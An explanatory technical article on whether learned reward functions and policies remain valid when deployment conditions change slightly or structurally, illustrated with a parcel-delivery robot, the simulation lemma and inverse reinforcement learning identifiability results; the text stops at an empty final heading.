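# Small versus large deployment changes and the stability of learned objectives

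## What a learned objective is and which changes count as small or structural

A learned objective is the goal an AI system in effect pursues after training, when nobody has written that goal down in full. A chess program's goal can be stated in one line, but a household robot's or a chat assistant's cannot, so developers have the system infer what people want from demonstrations of a task or from judgements about which of two attempts was better. The resulting objective may be an explicit scoring function or implicit in the system's behaviour. Developers then deploy the system in a setting that may differ a little or a lot from the one where they gathered the evidence.

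### A delivery robot as a decision process

Researchers usually model a robot's job, such as delivering parcels in an office building, as a Markov decision process (MDP), which has five parts. The states describe the situation at a given moment, including where the robot is, what it carries and how much charge it has left. The actions are what it can do, such as roll forward, call the lift or hand over a parcel. The dynamics give the probability of each possible next state for every state and action, since a wheel may slip or a lift may come late. The reward is a number for each step, high for results that people want. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards by multiplying a reward t steps away by γ^t.

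A policy is a rule that gives an action, or probabilities over actions, in each state. Its value is the average discounted sum of rewards from following it. The effective horizon, 1/(1−γ), is roughly the number of future steps that matter. It is 10 when γ is 0.9 and 100 when γ is 0.99.

Regret is the value lost by following a given policy instead of the best one. Suppose a delivery earns 10 points, nothing else counts, and γ is 0.99. A robot that delivers after 20 steps collects 10 × 0.99^20, or about 8.2 points. A robot that takes a detour and needs 40 steps collects about 6.7. If 20 steps is the best possible, the detour has a regret of about 1.5. *Adaptive Memory for Online Reinforcement Learning under Sparse Model Changes* (Maity, Modak and Toso, 2026) gives an upper bound on regret of 2R/(1−γ) when no single reward exceeds R in absolute value. This bound is ten times higher at γ = 0.99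 than at 0.9, so mistakes can lose more value in longer tasks.

Now the company moves the robot to a second building. The corridors, lifts and people are different, but the company presumably wants the same thing from the robot.

### Two ways to infer a reward

Ten points per delivery is a poor reward in practice because it leaves out everything else people care about, such as not brushing past someone carrying coffee. Inverse reinforcement learning tries to recover the fuller reward from behaviour. It starts with the states, the actions, the dynamics and recordings of an expert at work, and searches for a reward that explains the recordings, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward and searches for a good policy.

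*A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) describes a loop that most methods share. The algorithm starts with a candidate reward, often a weighted sum of features such as speed and distance from people, and solves the MDP for it. It then compares the resulting behaviour with the expert's, adjusts the weights to reduce the difference, and repeats. In one well-known application, engineers recovered an expert helicopter pilot's preferences over 24 features and used the recovered reward to train a helicopter to fly advanced manoeuvres. However, many rewards fit the same recordings. Even a reward of zero everywhere fits, because it makes every behaviour optimal. This ambiguity becomes important when the dynamics change.

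The other route is to ask people to compare. An annotator watches two fragments of behaviour, a and b, and picks the better one. The Bradley-Terry model links these choices to a reward R:

P(a preferred to b) = exp(R(a)) / (exp(R(a)) + exp(R(b)))

If the two fragments have equal rewards, the model predicts an even split. A gap of 1 predicts that people choose the better fragment 73% of the time, and a gap of 2 predicts 88%. Developers fit the reward model, R, by choosing the parameters that make the recorded choices most probable. Christiano and colleagues introduced the training procedure in 2017, and *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* (2025) describes it as a repeated cycle of collecting comparisons of recent behaviour, fitting the reward model to them, and training the policy on that reward model. The predictions depend only on the gap between two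 rewards, so adding 5 to every reward leaves them unchanged. Comparisons therefore cannot reveal the absolute level of reward, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) states explicitly.

Chat assistants get much of their training this way. The policy is the language model, and training raises its average score from the reward model while penalizing it for drifting too far from its starting point. The penalty uses the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another.

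### Three questions about one objective

Whether the robot's objective still holds in the second building could mean three things. Does the old policy still do well? Would a policy re-optimised for the inferred reward (planned or trained afresh against it in the new building) do well? Does the inferred reward still rank outcomes as people would?

Sources disagree about whether a learned policy remains usable after a slight change. Arora and Doshi report Stuart Russell's argument that even a slight change, such as a different noise level in the dynamics, will probably make the policy unusable, while the reward carries over and at most needs extending to new states. Andrew Ng and Russell called the reward "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task" (quoted in *Learning from humans*, The Gradient's introduction to the field). According to *Lifetime policy reuse and the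 importance of task capacity* (2021), a near-optimal policy stays near-optimal if the dynamics are highly similar in the states that matter, but strong changes may break it by leading the system into states where it performs badly. The second view is more plausible for slight changes. A parcel robot does not become useless because its wheels slip a bit more often, and perturbation bounds for MDPs limit how much performance it can lose. Russell's case for the reward could still be right, but it assumes that the inferred reward is correct.

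Good behaviour in the first building does not establish that. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) describes a user who prefers A to B to C and a system that has learned to rank A over C over B. While A is available, the system chooses it and its behaviour looks flawless. Suppose A is handing the parcel to its recipient, B is leaving it at reception, and C is leaving it on the floor outside a locked office. In the first building every recipient was at their desk, so nobody found out what the robot would do otherwise. In the second, half the desks are empty by four o'clock. A policy re-optimised for the inferred reward now leaves parcels on the floor, which exposes an error that was in the ranking from the start. The old policy of going to the desk and waiting wastes time but loses no parcels, so it can do better than the re-optimised one.

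*Combining Reward Information from Multiple Sources* (2021) gives the example of an expert showing a robot how to bake a cake. If the robot will only ever work in that kitchen, any reward that produces the right behaviour there is good enough. Another kitchen may have options that the demonstration never involved, and two rewards that produced the same behaviour in the first kitchen can produce different behaviour in the new one.

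Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, define a reward model's accuracy as the share of output pairs that it orders as the true reward does. They prove that even a perfectly accurate model can make training arbitrarily slow if it gives nearly the same score to all the outputs that the policy is likely to produce, because the training gradient is then close to zero. Results from *RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark for reward models, also suggest that more accurate reward models do not always lead to better training results. Eight reward models in its strong group scored between 55.5 and 68.5 on the benchmark. The language models trained on them with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, all finished between 59.5 and 60.7, and the lowest-scoring reward model produced the best of these results.

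Another reason, unrelated to training, is that an inferred reward can rank outcomes correctly and still lead to the wrong choice when results are uncertain. Suppose people value the handover at 10, reception at 9 and the floor at 0, while the inferred reward assigns them 10, 1 and 0. The robot must choose between reception for certain and an even chance of handover or floor. The gamble averages 5 under both sets of values, so people would prefer reception at 9, but the robot takes the gamble because its inferred reward for reception is only 1. This error never shows in a building where every action has a certain result.

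Errors can also be harmless. Gleave and colleagues give the extreme case of an environment that jumps to a random state whatever the agent does. Every policy there earns the same return, so regret is zero under any reward.

### Small changes and structural ones

From here on, a "small change" means one that is slight by a stated distance measure and leaves the reachable states, available actions, horizon and relevant correlations unchanged. A structural change alters what the system can reach, do or observe, how long effects last, or which features occur together.

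If the second building's floors have 2% more friction, the change is small, because every corridor is still there and the robot just slips a little less. A new door is structural if it opens rooms that the robot could never enter before, because the reward now has to score states that no demonstration covered. Adding a tool, such as an arm that can press lift buttons, is structural because it gives the robot new actions. A longer task is structural too. If the robot goes from single deliveries to planning a whole day's round, and γ rises from 0.9 to 0.99 to match, the calculation now includes the battery running flat in mid-afternoon, which it previously left out.

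The last kind is the easiest to miss because the floor plan, the actions and the horizon can all stay the same. Suppose the carpeted corridors in the first building were also the quiet ones. A robot that seeks out carpet and a robot that avoids crowds would behave identically there. But in a building with a crowded, carpeted lobby and quiet, tiled upper floors, the carpet-seeking robot would spend its day among the crowds. Seeking carpet is a proxy goal, which is a goal that matches the intended one in training but differs from it elsewhere.

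Some changes, such as doubling the friction, are neither small nor in themselves structural. A slight change in one number can also have a structural effect. For example, 2% less grip may make the robot slide back down a ramp it could otherwise climb, which puts a whole floor out of reach.

It also matters which part of the system's interaction with its environment has changed. Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish five: the starting state, the way the system observes the state, the implementation of the policy (engineers might compress it to run on a cheaper chip), the dynamics and the reward. If obstacles shift by one cell per step under a fixed rule, that movement is part of the dynamics, and it counts as a change only if the rule changes. They argue that anyone who claims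 robustness should name the component tested and the degree of the change, since no single method did best under every kind of change in the benchmarks and experiments they examined. None of the studies they mapped had tested a change in observation or in policy implementation. Their list has no separate entry for an added action or a longer horizon, which is a reason to keep structural change as a separate notion.

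### Why size needs a stated distance

If the parcel building has 1,000 states and five actions, there are 5,000 state-action pairs, each with its own distribution over next states. Locking one door changes perhaps two of these distributions, or 0.04%, but the change is large when measured by the largest shift in any one distribution. Total variation measures that shift as the biggest difference between the probabilities that the old and new distributions assign to the same event. A move through the door used to succeed every time and now fails every time, so the shift is 1, the maximum. Extra friction changes the distribution for every pair in which the robot moves, but if it lowers the chance of a slip from 5% to 4.9%, no distribution shifts by more than 0.001.

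Maity and colleagues measure change by the number of reward and transition entries that differ between one deployment and the next. In their model, at most a fraction ε of the entries changes, but each of those can change by any amount. They note that even a local change, such as a blocked route, may alter the best policy. Their algorithm handles these changes well if ε is no more than 2 divided by the number of states, with long-run average regret at most on the order of √(ε/H), where H is the number of observations per deployment. But the algorithm receives fresh observations of the true reward and replans after each one, so this guarantee does not cover a robot with a frozen policy or with a reward that engineers inferred once and never checked.

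Arora and Doshi observe that two rewards may agree almost everywhere and still produce very different behaviour, and that a policy may differ from the expert's only in one state, but one that determines whether the task succeeds. They recommend comparing the value of each policy under the true reward. This measure is sound, but it can be used only in test problems, where the true reward is known.

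The length of an edit is an even worse guide to whether a change is structural. Changing one line in a configuration file can raise a robot's time limit from ten minutes to ten hours, which is a structural change. In neural networks, a tiny edit can have an extreme effect. *Unveiling A Core Linguistic Region in Large Language Models* (2023) reports an experiment on LLaMA2-13B, a language model with 13 billion parameters. Multiplying one particular parameter by four made the model produce nonsense, while the same kind of change to a randomly chosen parameter made no noticeable difference.

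Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, looked for a measure of change that predicts forgetting, the loss of earlier skills when a model trains on a new task. On a small image-classification problem, measures of how far the weights had moved explained between 34% and 58% of the variation in forgetting. The KL divergence between the old and new models' outputs on the new task explained 96% of it, and 71% in language models. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found a weaker link, with a correlation of 0.52 and some cases where a larger divergence did not go with more forgetting. These results bear on learned objectives only by analogy, because losing a skill is not the same as acquiring a different objective. They do suggest measuring a change by how much it alters the model's outputs rather than its weights.

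### The hypothesis

The hypothesis is that a learned objective stays valid under a change that is small by a stated distance, with regret growing only gradually as the change gets larger. A structural change may make the objective fail abruptly, and good behaviour before such a change would be weak evidence of good behaviour after it. Whether the hypothesis holds may depend on whether it is tested on the old policy, the re-optimised policy or the ranking of outcomes.

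*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that, for a wide class of inference methods, a reward learned under one set of dynamics is not guaranteed to hold under another, even when the two are nearly equal. Many structural changes, however, do no harm. For example, a new door to a broom cupboard adds a state but makes little difference.

Anyone who deploys in stages relies on something like this hypothesis, often without stating it. The company tries its robot on one floor, then in one building, then across a campus, and each time treats the record so far as evidence about the next step. If the hypothesis holds, the company can concentrate its testing on the steps that alter structure and check the others lightly. If small changes can break an objective too, a clean record is much weaker evidence than it seems. Small steps also add up.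 Twenty successive increases of 2% come to nearly 49%, although none would have seemed worth testing on its own.

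## How much performance shifts when the environment shifts slightly

The extra friction in the parcel robot's second building changes each transition distribution by at most 0.001 in total variation. Suppose the company keeps the old policy there and the true reward is unchanged, so only the dynamics differ. The simulation lemma then limits how much value the robot can lose. Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh proved the original version in 2002 for systems that plan with an imperfect model of their surroundings, but it also applies to two real buildings.

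### The simulation lemma

Let every reward lie between 0 and 1, so that no state is worth less than 0 or more than 1/(1−γ). Fix the policy. Write P(s′|s) for the probability that a robot in state s is in state s′ one step later in the first building, and Q(s′|s) for the same probability in the second. For every s, the two distributions differ by at most ε in total variation. Let V(s) and W(s) be the values of state s in the first and second building. Each value is the reward now plus the discounted average value of the next state:

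V(s) = r(s) + γ Σ P(s′|s) V(s′)

W(s) = r(s) + γ Σ Q(s′|s) W(s′)

Subtract the second line from the first. The rewards cancel, and adding and subtracting γ Σ Q(s′|s) V(s′) splits the rest into two parts:

V(s) − W(s) = γ Σ [P(s′|s) − Q(s′|s)] V(s′) + γ Σ Q(s′|s) [V(s′) − W(s′)]

The first part is the damage from a single step. The new dynamics redirect at most ε of the probability, and at worst it goes from a state worth 1/(1−γ) to a state worth 0, so this part is at most γε/(1−γ). The second part carries forward whatever gap already exists at the next state. If D is the largest gap in any state, the second part is at most γD. So D ≤ γε/(1−γ) + γD, and solving for D gives the lemma:

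D ≤ γε/(1−γ)²

The bound grows roughly with the square of the effective horizon, because one bad step can forfeit a whole horizon's reward and could happen at any step within the horizon. With ε = 0.001, the bound is 0.09 out of a possible 10 at γ = 0.9, and 9.9 out of a possible 100 at γ = 0.99.

If the reward also differs, by at most δ in every state, the bound grows by δ/(1−γ), which has only one factor of the horizon, 1/(1−γ). *A Survey on Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2022) concludes that errors in the reward are less severe than errors in the dynamics. This is true when δ is small in every state, but an inferred reward may be badly wrong in states that no demonstration covered, which would make δ large.

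### A machine that breaks for good

A machine earns 1 per step and breaks with probability ε after each step. Once broken it earns nothing, ever. Its value while working satisfies V = 1 + γ(1−ε)V, so V = 1/(1−γ+γε). A machine that never breaks is worth 1/(1−γ). The share of value lost is therefore

γε/(1−γ+γε)

For ε = 0.001 the losses are as follows, next to the limit that the original lemma sets on them.

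| Discount factor γ | Effective horizon | Share of value lost | Limit from the original lemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| 0.99 | 100 | 9% | 9.9% |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 50% | 99.9% |
| 0.9999 | 10,000 | 91% | 1,000% |

Discounting works like a chance of 1−γ that the task ends after each step. A 0.001 chance of breakage at each step adds a second way for it to end. At γ = 0.999 the two chances are equal, so breakage removes about half the value. Whether a transition probability of 0.001 is large or small therefore depends on how it compares with 1−γ.

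The last row of the table is absurd, since nothing can lose ten times its value. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, trace the fault to the recursion in the proof. It lets the new dynamics redirect a fresh ε of the probability at every step without limit, so after 2,000 steps at ε = 0.001 the count of redirected probability stands at 200%. They count the probability that the two processes still share. Each step preserves at least a fraction 1−ε of it, so after t steps the shared part is at least (1−ε)^t, which is about 14% after 2,000 steps. Only the remainder can cost anything, and it costs at most 1 per step. Summing γ^t × [1 − (1−ε)^t] over all steps gives, with unchanged rewards,

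D ≤ 1/(1−γ) − 1/(1−γ+γε)

The breaking machine loses exactly this amount, which is how Lobel and Parr show that the bound can't be improved. (They measure distance by the sum of absolute differences, which is twice the total variation, so their formula has ε/2 where this one has ε.) The original lemma is still the best linear approximation for very small ε. The new bound is better when the horizon is long, where it never exceeds the value available to lose.

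Many tasks have a fixed length and no discounting. Over H steps, the machine loses H − [1 − (1−ε)^H]/ε, again in the worst case. For the same machine with ε = 0.001, the loss is 4.8% of the total over 100 steps, 37% over 1,000 and 90% over 10,000.

### When a tiny probability decides the long run

As γ approaches 1, the discounted value multiplied by 1−γ approaches the average reward per step over an endless run. *Singularly perturbed linear programs and Markov decision processes* (Avrachenkov, Filar and colleagues, 2016) uses this link to derive one planning problem from the other. For the machine, this product is (1−γ)/(1−γ+γε), which equals 1 at every γ if ε is 0, but tends to 0 as γ approaches 1 if ε is even slightly larger. A machine with a one-in-a-million chance of breaking at each step therefore has the same long-run average, 0, as one that breaks on the first step.

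Mathematicians call this a singular perturbation. In *Singular Perturbations of Markov Chains and Decision Processes*, Avrachenkov, Filar and Haviv contrast it with a regular perturbation, whose effect shrinks to zero along with the change. They illustrate the singular kind with an example by Paul Schweitzer, which can be pictured as a robot in one of two rooms joined by a door. If the door is locked, a robot that starts in the left room stays there forever. If the robot has an ε/2 chance per step of moving to the other room, then in the long run it spends half its time in each, for any ε above 0.

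The cause is a change in the groups of states that the system can never leave. Abbad and Filar (1991) note in *Aggregation-Disaggregation Algorithm for E2-Singularly Perturbed Limiting Average Markov Control Problems* that the long-run distribution jumps when the perturbation reaches zero if the perturbation alters these groups. With the door locked, there are two closed groups, the left room and the right room, and unlocking it merges them. The unbreakable machine also has two closed groups, working and broken, and any chance of breakage leaves only the broken state. Each change is tiny by every distance measure used here, but it is structural because it alters which states the system eventually reaches.

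This jump gives at most partial support to the hypothesis that structural changes are the dangerous ones, because it exists only in the limit as γ approaches 1. At any fixed γ below 1, the loss rises continuously from zero, though it may rise steeply, and a break rate of 0.001 has little effect on a 100-step job. A change that is small by definition can also do large damage when the horizon is long. If γ = 0.999 and a machine's probability of breaking rises from 0.001 to 0.002, no new state becomes reachable and the distance moved is again 0.001, but the value falls by a third, from about 500 to 334.

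Allowing for repair changes the estimated loss more than any refinement of the bound. *A Critical Account of Perturbation Analysis of Markov Chains* (Abbas, Berkhout and Heidergott, 2016) analyzes a two-state chain that breaks with probability p and recovers with probability q. In the long run, it works for a share q/(p+q) of the time, which is 99% when p = 0.001 and q = 0.1. With repair, the perturbation is regular, because this share tends to 1 as p tends to 0. With discount factor γ, the loss is γp/(1−γ+γq+γp), which stays below 1% at every γ for these values of p and q. Without repair, the loss was 50% at γ = 0.999 and 91% at γ = 0.9999.

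More generally, the sensitivity of this chain is 1/(p+q), so it grows without limit as both breakage and repair become rare. In larger systems, sensitivity also depends on how the states are connected. Abbas and colleagues compare a ring of states, where each leads only to its neighbours, with a star, where every state is at most two steps from any other. One standard measure of sensitivity grows in proportion to the size of the ring but does not depend on the number of states in the star, because the star recovers quickly from a disturbance.

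Treating a rare event as impossible in a model can lead a planner to solve the wrong problem. Abbad and Filar study systems made of nearly independent parts, such as networks of dams, connected only by rare interventions. They point out that the problem to solve when those interventions become very rare is entirely different from the problem with the interventions removed.

*First-order sensitivity of the optimal value in a Markov decision model* (Kern, Simroth and Zähle, 2019) describes the same habit in logistics, where planners often leave out unlikely events because they have no data on them. It proposes calculating how fast the best achievable value changes as the probability of an omitted event rises slightly from zero, and collecting data on the event if the rate is high. For a 1,000-step run of the machine with ε = 0.001, this kind of calculation predicts a loss of about 500 steps'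 reward. The actual loss is 368, so the estimate is crude, but it is large enough to show that the model should include breakage.

### Do AI agents fail like the machine?

Toby Ord proposed in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) that an AI agent on a long task may have a fixed chance of ruining the attempt at each step. Researchers describe agents by the length of task they complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a human. If the chance of failure per minute of that time is constant, this length is a half-life, and the agent should succeed 80% of the time on tasks about a third as long.

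Ord has since withdrawn the idea. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) quotes his later conclusion that the failure rate probably declines as a task goes on, and then disputes the evidence for that too. If an agent fails at a high constant rate on hard tasks and a low constant rate on easy ones, it tends to fail early on the hard ones, so the pooled failure rate falls with length even though the rate within each task stays constant. Data that compare different tasks cannot distinguish the two explanations. The machine is therefore a worst case for agents, and no one has shown that it describes them.

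*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) starts by calculating that an agent with 99% reliability per step has a less than 50% chance of completing 69 steps without error. The paper treats this only as a baseline, because agents can notice and correct mistakes, and because mistakes are not independent. With SWE-agent, a coding agent then running on GPT-4, attempts to edit a file eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time, but only 57.2% of the time after one edit had failed. In the paper's model, where an error first contaminates the work and may later become fatal, survival over long runs depends mainly on how often the agent detects and repairs errors. This agrees with the two-state chain and suggests that a deployment change that removes an agent's means of recovery, such as an undo function or a test suite, may matter more than one that makes each step slightly less reliable.

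### When the best policy flips

So far the policy has stayed fixed. If the company plans afresh for each new environment, a minute change can produce completely different behaviour.

Suppose an operator must choose once, at the start, between the fast machine, which can break, and a sturdier one that earns only 0.91 per step but never breaks. With γ = 0.99, the sturdy machine is worth exactly 91. The fast machine is worth 91.07 if it breaks with probability 0.00099, and 90.99 if it breaks with probability 0.001. An increase of 0.00001 in that probability therefore makes the sturdy machine the better choice, but an operator who keeps the fast machine loses less than 0.01.

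The loss is small because the change can move the value of any policy only slightly. Call the largest possible move D. The old best policy loses at most D, and its new rival gains at most D. Since the old policy was at least as good before the change, the rival can now lead by at most 2D. Lobel and Parr give the same limit for a policy that is optimal in an approximate model and then runs in the real environment. This answers the first of the three questions about the robot. If its policy was optimal by the true reward in the first building, its regret in the second is at most twice the simulation bound.

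Xu (2025) proves in *The Policy Cliff* that when rewards change, the value of each action under the best policy changes by at most 1/(1−γ) times the largest change in any reward, so values are stable. A uniquely best action also stays best if the change is small enough, but when two actions tie for best, an arbitrarily small change can make either one the only best action.

How often such ties occur is debatable. *Logarithmic regret of exploration in average reward Markov decision processes* (Boone and Gaujal, 2025) shows that almost all models keep their optimal actions if the change in reward is small enough, but that change may have to be far smaller than engineers can measure, as with the two machines. Xu also argues that ties are common in language models, because many chains of reasoning lead to the same correct answer and all receive the same reward if it depends only on the answer.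 That seems right for rewards of this kind, and it makes Boone and Gaujal's result less reassuring.

One remedy is to reward the policy for some randomness. Xu proves that this makes behaviour change smoothly with the reward. If the operator chooses each machine with a probability proportional to the exponential of its value, the chance of choosing the fast one falls from 52% to 50% instead of from 100% to 0%. However, the policy then sometimes picks an action with a slightly lower estimated value.

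Some flips in the best policy are harmful. *Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning via Function Encoders* (2024) describes an agent facing a treadmill. An agent faster than the treadmill can reach an upper room and collect a reward of 10, while a slower one gets pushed back to a lower room where the reward is 1. Most changes of speed don't affect the best policy, but crossing the threshold flips it and cuts the attainable reward from 10 to 1. The lemma still holds because the outcome of the decisive move has shifted by the maximum of 1, as it does when a door is newly locked, however little the speed changed.

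Measuring ε by average accuracy can also mislead. The lemma requires the largest error over every state that matters, which Luo and colleagues note is hard to assess in practice. They give a version that uses the average error on the states in the data, measured by KL divergence, plus a term for how far the new policy departs from the one that collected the data. This bound can be measured but is very loose. At γ = 0.99, an average divergence of 0.0001 gives a bound of 140, when the highest possible value is 100.

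The extra term is needed because re-optimising a policy steers it towards states where the model is wrong in its favour. Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, observe that a model can be 99% accurate on average and still fail on one crucial transition that a policy learns to visit repeatedly. They train the simulator against an opponent that searches for such transitions. In their control tasks, this cut prediction error in the regions that mattered by a factor of 1.5 to 2.2, and policies trained purely in simulation came close to the best real performance.

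### The same flip under a wrong reward

The choice between the two machines barely mattered because the operator judged both by the true reward. Now suppose that the operator relies on an inferred reward that counts only output, and that the sturdy machine is so loud that the people beside it would value it at 0.5 per step instead of 0.91. When the fast machine breaks with probability 0.00099, a policy optimised for the inferred reward chooses the fast machine, and nobody notices anything wrong. If that probability rises to 0.001, a re-optimised policy switches to the sturdy machine. The switch gains less than 0.01 by the inferred reward but lowers the true value from about 91 to 50.

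If the operator had kept the old policy, its true return would have fallen from 91.07 to 90.99. The simulation lemma covers this case because it limits how much the true return of an unchanged policy can move, whether or not anyone has specified the true reward correctly. The 2D limit does not apply to the operator who switched, because its proof requires the new policy to be the best one under the true reward, and this policy was best only under the inferred reward.

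## When an inferred reward stays valid under new dynamics

The operator who switched machines lost about 41 points of true value because the inferred reward left out the noise. Many different rewards explain the same expert behaviour perfectly but can favour different policies once the dynamics change, so requiring a perfect fit would not rule out such losses. An engineer needs a reward that transfers, meaning that a policy optimised for it in the new environment also does well by the true reward. Theorists have studied whether rewards transfer between environments that differ only slightly, and two of their main results seem to contradict each other.

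### Rewards that fit the same behaviour

Let the reward depend on the current state s, the action a and the next state s′. Take any function Φ that assigns a number, called a potential, to each state, and define a second reward:

R₂(s, a, s′) = R₁(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

This is potential shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell described in 1999. The first step of a path adds γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀) to the return, and the second adds γ times γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁). The two Φ(s₁) terms cancel, as do the terms for every later state, leaving only −Φ(s₀). The return of every path from the same starting state therefore changes by the same amount, so the ranking of policies stays the same.

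The other source of ambiguity is next-state redistribution, which is any change that moves reward between the possible next states but keeps the average for each state and action. For example, when the parcel robot leaves a parcel at reception, either of two receptionists may sign for it, with equal probability. A reward could include a bonus of x when the first one signs and a penalty of x when the second does. The robot cannot influence who signs, and the two amounts average to zero, so it behaves the same way whether x is 0 or 1,000.

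Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, note that only shaping, redistribution and multiplying every reward by the same positive number preserve the ranking of all policies in a given environment. They also consider two standard models of an imperfect expert. A Boltzmann-rational expert picks each action with a probability that rises exponentially with its long-run value. A maximum-entropy expert maximises reward plus a bonus for randomness. Under either model, the expert's policy determines the reward up to shaping and redistribution. An engineer who uses the right model and sees enough behaviour therefore recovers the correct ranking of policies for the building where the expert worked. A flawless expert's behaviour gives less information because it shows which actions are best but not by how much.

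### Why the smallest change can remove the guarantee

*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, by the same two researchers, proves that an inferred reward may not stay valid under even slightly different dynamics. The proof covers every model of the expert in which redistribution leaves behaviour unchanged, including the three just mentioned. If the dynamics differ in even a single state, the inferred reward is no longer guaranteed to give the right optimal policies.

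A stronger theorem uses a distance between rewards that runs from 0, when two rewards rank all policies the same way, to 1, when their rankings are reversed. For any expert policy, there are two rewards that both fit it but whose distance in the new environment is arbitrarily close to 1, no matter how similar the two environments are.

Skalse and Abate illustrate the mechanism with a robot on a slippery grid that wraps around at its edges. When the robot chooses "right", it moves right, up-right or down-right with equal probability, and the other three actions slip in the same way. The two rewards below have the property they describe, and both depend only on where the robot ends up relative to where it was.

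| Actual movement | First reward | Second reward |
|---|---|---|
| Straight right | 1 | −1 |
| Diagonally right | 1 | 2 |
| Straight left | −1 | 1 |
| Diagonally left | −1 | −2 |
| Straight up or down | 0 | 0 |

On the slippery floor, choosing "right" earns an average of 1 under the first reward and (−1 + 2 + 2)/3, also 1, under the second. Choosing "left" earns −1 under both, and "up" and "down" earn 0, so an expert would behave identically under either reward. On a dry floor, where every move goes straight, the robot would go right under the first reward and left under the second. The example shows how the ambiguity works, but not that a tiny change is enough to make the behaviors differ, since the chance of slipping falls from two thirds to zero.

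Changing the discount factor causes a similar problem. Two further theorems show that a reward inferred under one discount factor is not guaranteed to stay valid under another, however close the two are, unless the choice of action never affects the next state. In that case, the agent never has to choose between a smaller reward now and a larger one later.

Suppose the robot can go from the hall to an office either directly or by way of a charging point. We can modify any reward by adding γX to the step from the hall to the charging point and subtracting X from the step from there to the office. With γ = 0.99 and X = 100, the detour gains 99 and then loses 100 one step later, which is discounted to 99, so behaviour does not change. If γ then falls to 0.98 and the rewards stay the same, the loss is discounted to 98 and the detour gains 1. If the detour was worse by half a point, the robot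 now takes it. A large enough X can outweigh any difference between the routes.

This change is potential shaping with Φ = X at the charging point. Shaping written in terms of the next state is harmless under new dynamics because the potentials still cancel along every path, but they stop cancelling when γ changes.

The engineer can also assume the wrong dynamics or discount factor for the expert during inference. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* proves that if either is even slightly wrong, the inferred reward may have the wrong optimal policies in any environment, including the original one. This is a problem when the expert is a person, because nobody knows a person's discount factor exactly, and behavioural research suggests that people do not discount exponentially.

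### A guarantee for nearby dynamics

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024) prove in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a reward learned from a single expert transfers approximately to similar dynamics. In their setting, rewards depend only on the state and action, the expert maximises reward plus a bonus for randomness, and all the rewards under consideration lie within a distance D of one another.

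With 100 states and four actions, a reward is a list of 400 numbers, which they treat as a point in a 400-dimensional space. For each state and action, potential shaping adds γ times the average potential of the next state, minus the potential of the current one. Each of the 100 states can be given any potential, so the possible additions form a 100-dimensional subspace. Two rewards whose difference lies in this subspace produce the same behaviour.

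The averages depend on the transition probabilities, so new dynamics change the subspace. A difference that had no effect on behaviour in the first building may then lie partly outside the subspace for the second, and the part outside affects which policy is best.

Principal angles measure the tilt. To find the first, take the pair of directions, one from each subspace, with the smallest angle between them. Then repeat the search among directions perpendicular to those already chosen until none remain. The first angle is always zero, because adding a constant to every reward has no effect on behaviour in either building. The last and largest, θ_max, limits how much of a hidden difference can stick out. The theorem is

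regret ≤ (2/η) × max{2ε̂/σ, D² sin² θ_max}

Here ε̂ is how far the expert falls short of optimal behaviour under the inferred reward, and η and σ are positive constants that depend on the environment and the expert's randomness. If the expert is nearly optimal under the inferred reward, the inferred and true rewards must be close, apart from a difference in the old subspace. The tilt exposes at most D sin θ_max of that difference. Regret is then at most the square of the total remaining distance, divided by 2η. So as the new dynamics approach the old, the bound falls smoothly to a level set by the quality of the fit, as the hypothesis about small changes predicts.

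How close the dynamics must be is another matter. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also prove that

sin θ_max ≤ γ/(1−γ) × √(states/actions) × ‖P − P′‖

where the last factor is the spectral norm, the most that the difference between the two transition matrices can stretch a vector of length 1. With γ = 0.99, 100 states and four actions, the first two factors multiply to 99 × 5 = 495. A sine never exceeds 1, so the inequality is informative only if the norm is below about 0.002.

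Even a small increase in friction may fail this test. Suppose the parcel robot moves on a 10-by-10 grid that wraps around, stays in place when it slips, and its chance of slipping falls from 5% to 4.9%. No distribution shifts by more than 0.001 in total variation, but the spectral norm is 0.004, twice the limit.

That limit can be far too pessimistic. Engineers who know both sets of transition probabilities can calculate the angle directly, and for this friction change the sine of the largest angle is only about 0.000025. Slipping on the spot delays every move equally, which has almost the same effect as a tiny change in the discount factor. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, D is at most 20. A simpler inequality in the paper limits regret to twice the remaining distance between the rewards, so if the engineer knows the expert's policy exactly, the robot loses at most about 0.001 per step on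 average.

With a finite set of demonstrations, the guarantee is much weaker because ε̂ is no longer zero and the theorem divides it by σ. For the same grid, with the usual entropy bonus at a weight of 1, the paper's lower bound on σ is less than 10⁻¹⁵⁰. Replacing that bonus with one based on Tsallis entropy raises the bound to about 10⁻¹⁵. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour acknowledge that these worst-case constants are large and might be improved. For long tasks, the theorem establishes how regret depends on the change in dynamics, but it doesn't give a realistic number of demonstrations to collect.

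### How both results can be true

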